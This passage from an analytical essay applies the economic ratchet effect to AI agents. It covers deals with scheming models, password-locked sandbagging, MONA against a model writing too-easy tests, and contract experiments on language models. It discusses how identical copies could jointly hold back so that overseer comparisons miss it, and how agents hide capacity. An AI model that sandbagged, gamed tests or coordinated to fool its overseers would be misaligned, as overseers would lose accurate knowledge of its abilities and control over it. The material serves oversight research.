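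Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying a misaligned system to demonstrate its misalignment, stop sabotaging research or report security flaws. An AI system can't enforce a contract in court, so the payment would go to a foundation whose trustees represented the system's interests. The foundation would invest most of the money until people could check that the system had kept its side of the deal. However, the system has a reason to reveal nothing until it is confident that the developer won't use the information against it. Negotiating is also riskier for the system than for the developer, because the developer keeps whatever it learns, while the system by default forgets the conversation.

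Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* adds that people control so much of what an AI system sees that it may have trouble telling a real promise from a false one. In the Kimi experiment, Haroen and colleagues used artificial documents to make a model believe that a high score would count against it. A developer could presumably use the same technique to make a model believe a false promise.

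A more hopeful essay, *a taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned ais*, recommends quick payments that the system can verify and nobody can take back, instead of promises about the distant future. It also suggests telling every system to negotiate as if it were misaligned, so that the developer can't tell from the negotiation whether it is. In the ratchet models' terms, all types would deliberately pool until one decided the offer was worth accepting.

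A quick payment removes doubt about whether the developer will pay, but the developer could still use what it has learned to raise the agent's quotas. If hiding capacity gets an agent easier quotas worth 3 points a day, one payment has to make up for losing those points on every day it expects to keep working. Payment can also encourage the behavior it is meant to reveal. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* warns that a system offered money for evidence of its past scheming might scheme, keep the evidence and sell it. A planner who paid for hidden reserves would likewise have given directors a reason to hide more.

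In one experiment, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it didn't want to do and offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Transformer reports that the model took the deal more than 75 percent of the time and the researchers paid the $4,000. But the money changed the model's behaviour no more than a chance to take its objections to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The chance to object seems to have mattered more than the payment.

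### Judging agents against their peers

A planner can also weaken the link between a factory's output and its target by basing the target on the average output of a group of similar factories. If 50 mills share such a target, a mill that makes ten extra tonnes raises it by only a fifth of a tonne.

IESE's *The Tao of target setting* (2015) describes a study by Carmen Aranda, Javier Arellano and Tony Dávila, who followed 376 branches of a travel company, all selling the same products, for five years. Supervisors who compared branches could better distinguish lasting gains, such as those from new technology, from bursts of effort that staff could not keep up, and could avoid raising targets in response to those bursts. The article doesn't estimate how much more the branches sold as a result, so it is better evidence of how supervisors set targets than of how staff responded.

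*Performance Comparisons and Dynamic Incentives* (Meyer and Vickers, 1997) shows that comparing agents can also make the ratchet worse, depending on what the agents have in common. Suppose half the variation in a mill's output comes from its lasting capacity and half from that year's luck, such as whether coal arrives on time. The planner estimates the mill's capacity first from its own output alone, and then from its output and a second mill's.

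| What the planner sees | Rise in the mill's estimated capacity for each extra tonne it makes |
|---|---|
| The mill alone | 0.50 tonnes |
| A second mill with similar capacity (correlation 0.8) | 0.40 tonnes |
| A second mill with similar luck (correlation 0.8) | 0.60 tonnes |

When the mills have similar equipment, the planner can judge the first mill's capacity partly from the second mill's output, and so relies less on the first mill's own results. When they share a coal supplier, the planner can use the comparison to allow for luck in coal deliveries. The first mill's output then shows its capacity more reliably, so its director has more reason to hold back.

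Copies of one AI model with the same tools have the same underlying ability, which makes them useful for comparison, but copies with the same instructions are also likely to make similar choices. If an overseer compares 100 copies with independent luck, each copy's result has a weight of only about 1 percent in the overseer's estimate, so an agent that took the other copies' behaviour as given would have almost no reason to hold back. But if all 100 hold back by ten requests, the estimate falls by 9.9, and no copy looks unusual. Most of the students in Cardella and Depew's experiment held back as a group only after they had talked, but identical copies might do so without communicating. An overseer could add agents based on other models, but they are less useful as a standard if their abilities differ.

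### Letting workers and employers switch

Workers have less to fear from a harder target if they can leave. In the early 1930s, the sociologist Stanley Mathewson recorded that pieceworkers at an American tyre plant pushed their earnings up to $12 a day. Their employer cut the rate, and afterwards they were careful to earn no more than $7. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2010), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, quote this case and test whether workers still hold back output when they or their employers have an alternative.

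The experiment involved 159 students in France. Some played firms that rented out a food stand, and others played talented workers who paid rent to run it. A computer played the less talented workers, who made up two thirds of the workforce. In the first stage, the rent was 15, and workers chose high or low output. The firm saw the output but not the worker's talent. It then set a rent of 30 or 66 for a second stage, which counted twice as much.

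A talented worker who chose high output earned 35 in the first stage and 34 in the second if the firm then charged the high rent, for a total of 69. A talented worker who chose low output earned 22.5 in the first stage and 70 in the second if the firm then charged the low rent, for a total of 92.5.

| Version | Talented workers choosing high output, single-stage game | Talented workers choosing high output, first of two stages | Firms charging high rent after high output |
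|---|---|---|---|
| One firm for each worker | 92.9% | 37.9% | 92.5% |
| Two firms for each worker | 95.6% | 100% | 30.0% |
| Two workers for each firm | 100% | 88.4% | 93.8% |

Without competition, most talented workers held back once there was a second stage, but nobody did when there were two firms for each worker. A firm that charged a productive worker the high rent lost that worker to the other firm in 51 of 54 cases. With two workers for each firm, productive workers still faced the high rent, but holding back was no longer a safe way to avoid it. After a worker produced low output, firms turned first to the other worker in 37 percent of cases, compared with 9 percent after high output.

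The sample was small. All 180 first-stage choices in the version with two firms came from nine talented workers, and four of the 14 talented workers in the version without competition never held back. The difference is still too large to attribute to a few unusual participants.

AI agents don't choose their overseers, so they can't escape a harder target by leaving. But an overseer can often replace an agent, as the firms could in the version with two workers. An orchestrator can choose from a pool of agents, and a company can buy from several developers. Replacement can work even if an agent doesn't want to keep its job, because agents that hold back gradually drop out of use. For this to happen, the overseer has to compare agents on the same tasks rather than by how well each meets its own quota. Competition also gives developers a reason to train agents that exaggerate what they can do.

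### Moving managers and resetting agents

In 1987 Barry Ickes and Larry Samuelson showed that an employer could reduce the ratchet effect by committing to move employees between jobs. Charness and colleagues note that this result concerns hidden information about the job, such as how much a new machine can produce. An employee who will leave the machine next year loses nothing when its target rises. Moving the employee helps less if the hidden information is the employee's own talent, because the employer can still use what it has learned about the employee in the next job.

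Rotation gives directors less reason to make improvements that raise output only after they leave. Suppose repairing a furnace lowers a mill's output by ten tonnes this quarter and raises it by five tonnes in each of the next four. The mill gains ten tonnes overall, but a director who leaves at the end of this quarter bears only the loss.

An overseer can go further with an AI agent and erase its memory every evening. The agent then has no later target to protect, though its training may still have given it a general tendency to hold back. But it also loses whatever it has learned about the job. Erasing memory also conflicts with making promises, because the agent can't learn from experience that its overseer keeps them.

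Developers can also shorten an agent's horizon during training. In January 2025 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). Ordinary reinforcement learning can make an agent more likely to repeat a step because it led to a high score later. MONA bases the reward for each step only on its immediate result and an overseer's judgement of whether it is a sensible step towards the goal.

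In one MONA experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which had to pass them. Ordinary training led the model to write tests that were too easy. Under MONA, the test-writing step received no reward when the program later passed, so training did not reinforce writing easy tests.

The same reasoning applies to an agent that holds back today to get an easier target tomorrow. Under MONA, holding back would earn no credit for tomorrow's higher score, unless the overseer mistakenly approved of it. Farquhar and colleagues did not test the method on a ratchet, however. MONA also limits long-term planning, because training won't encourage a step if the overseer can't see why it will be useful later. For example, an overseer who noticed only the lost output would not approve the furnace repair, even though an engineer would.

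### Finding out what the agent can do

An agent has nothing to gain from hiding its capacity if the overseer can measure it. Soviet inspectors had to visit factories one at a time, and directors could prepare for them.

An imperfect audit can still discourage holding back. In the earlier example, an agent that could clear 60 support requests a day earned 12.4 points with full effort on both days and 15.4 by holding back on the first. If an audit reveals the hidden capacity and the overseer sets the second target at 60, holding back earns only 6.4 points. With a probability *p* of discovery, holding back earns 15.4 − 9*p* on average, so full effort is better once *p* exceeds one third, even without an extra penalty.

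Overseers can audit an AI agent better than they can audit a factory. They can copy the agent, remove the copy's notes about how they set targets, and give it the same work. Developers can also train a model further, on correct examples or with a reward for good results, to see how much its performance improves.

Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues tested this kind of training in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Training them again on a few good demonstrations, without the password, was often enough to bring back the hidden ability. The method was less reliable without good demonstrations, which people may be unable to provide for tasks a model does better than they do.

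These models had learned a simple rule for when to do badly, so they may have been easier to retrain than a model that tried to resist. Further training can also teach a model something new, so a higher score afterwards doesn't prove that it was holding back before. This matters a great deal for judging whether an agent has misled its overseer, but it may not matter much for setting a target, since the overseer mainly needs to know what the agent can do after training.

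### Whether incentives suit AI agents at all

A promise of easier targets or a larger budget can only work if the agent responds to it. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that pay-for-performance carries over readily to AI agents, because it relies on self-interest, which they arguably lack. Developers might be able to build self-interest in, but an agent that cared about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else. Kolt also thinks incentives often address the wrong problem. A chief executive who profits at the shareholders' expense has the wrong motives, whereas a customer-service agent that gets a company's policies wrong is more likely to lack competence.

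Kolt makes a legal argument, without experiments. The distinction between motivation and competence is useful, but it doesn't fit everything agents do. Most of the agents in BAITBENCH usually recognised or questioned the shortcut and took it anyway.

Offering AI models money has so far done little. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting zeros in a table. Promising payment for each correct answer had no detectable effect. But the experiment left little room for one, because the models already got at least 90 percent of answers right on four of the tasks, and on others, such as counting zeros, they seem to have been limited by ability. The researchers also capped the length of each response, so a model could not reason for much longer when offered payment.

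The bonuses mentioned in Su's prompts made no clear difference either. The stronger model and the retry raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60 to 100 percent, but at 4.8 times the cost. At that price, the extra spending yields more successes for the money only when the cheaper arrangement succeeds less than 21 percent of the time (1/4.8). Su treats such resources as part of an incentive contract, but this result doesn't show that an agent worked harder to earn them, because better resources can raise success without any incentive.

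Contracts work much better on a program whose goal is to maximise its own income. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, model an agent that receives a share α of the value of its output, pays for its own computing, and secretly chooses which language model to run and for how long. For a model whose accuracy can't exceed *M*, and which is worth running only if α is above some level τ, the agent's best choice gives an accuracy of

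$$M\left(1-\frac{\tau}{\alpha}\right).$$

Suppose a cheap model can get at most 60 percent of answers right and is worth running when the agent's share of the value is above 0.04, while a better model can get at most 90 percent right and is worth running above 0.09. With a share of 0.20, the agent uses the cheap model and gets 48 percent of answers right. It switches to the better model only when its share reaches about 0.42, where accuracy jumps from 54 to 71 percent. The principal does slightly better by paying 0.42 than 0.20, because it keeps value equal to 41 percentage points of accuracy instead of 38.

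Sreenivas and Larson ran simulations based on the measured performance of real language models. Simple learning programs played the principal and the agent, with the agent learning which choices earned it the most, and they settled close to the predicted contract. The language models only answered the questions used to measure their performance, so the result doesn't show how a language model would respond to a contract.

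Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested language models in a text game. In one version, a model could either answer a question for 0.35 points or, for a fee, discover a hazard facing another agent. Discovering the hazard earned the team 1 point, and the model received a stated share of it. With a fee of 0.10 points, a model that cared only about its own points should have chosen to discover the hazard when its share was above 45 percent. Three models changed their choice close to the predicted point as the fee and the share varied.

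| Model | Paid when it would lose 0.05 points | Paid when it would break even | Paid when it would gain 0.05 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |

Other models were less responsive. Muse Spark 1.1 paid more often when its share was higher, but never switched as the theory predicts. Claude Fable 5 paid in 97.9 percent of cases where paying would lose it points, although it understood the payoffs perfectly. In its written reasoning, it sometimes accepted the loss to protect the other agent. Opus 4.8 also paid in 46.3 percent of cases where it stood to lose, so its own payoff doesn't fully explain its choices either.

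Malenfant also adapted models to the game, and the results show how a contract can go wrong. One method repeatedly rewrote Muse's instructions to improve the overall score. The team's success rate rose from 22.2 to 100 percent, but Muse almost stopped looking for hazards because the new instructions relied on the best-looking option always being the dangerous one. When Malenfant changed this pattern, success fell to 12.5 percent in one test and to zero in another. Another method credited an agent for how much its information changed the outcome. With this method, Muse and Opus kept looking for hazards and succeeded under all the patterns.

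These findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of incentive. Belotti and colleagues offered models money for a task they were already trying to do, while Malenfant made the payoff the model's assigned objective. Malenfant may therefore have partly measured obedience to instructions, an objection that critics also raised against the early sandbagging studies. Neither experiment made later terms harder after good results. An agent that ignored offers of money would have no reason to hold back for the sake of future pay, but an agent instructed to maximise its total score over many contracts might.
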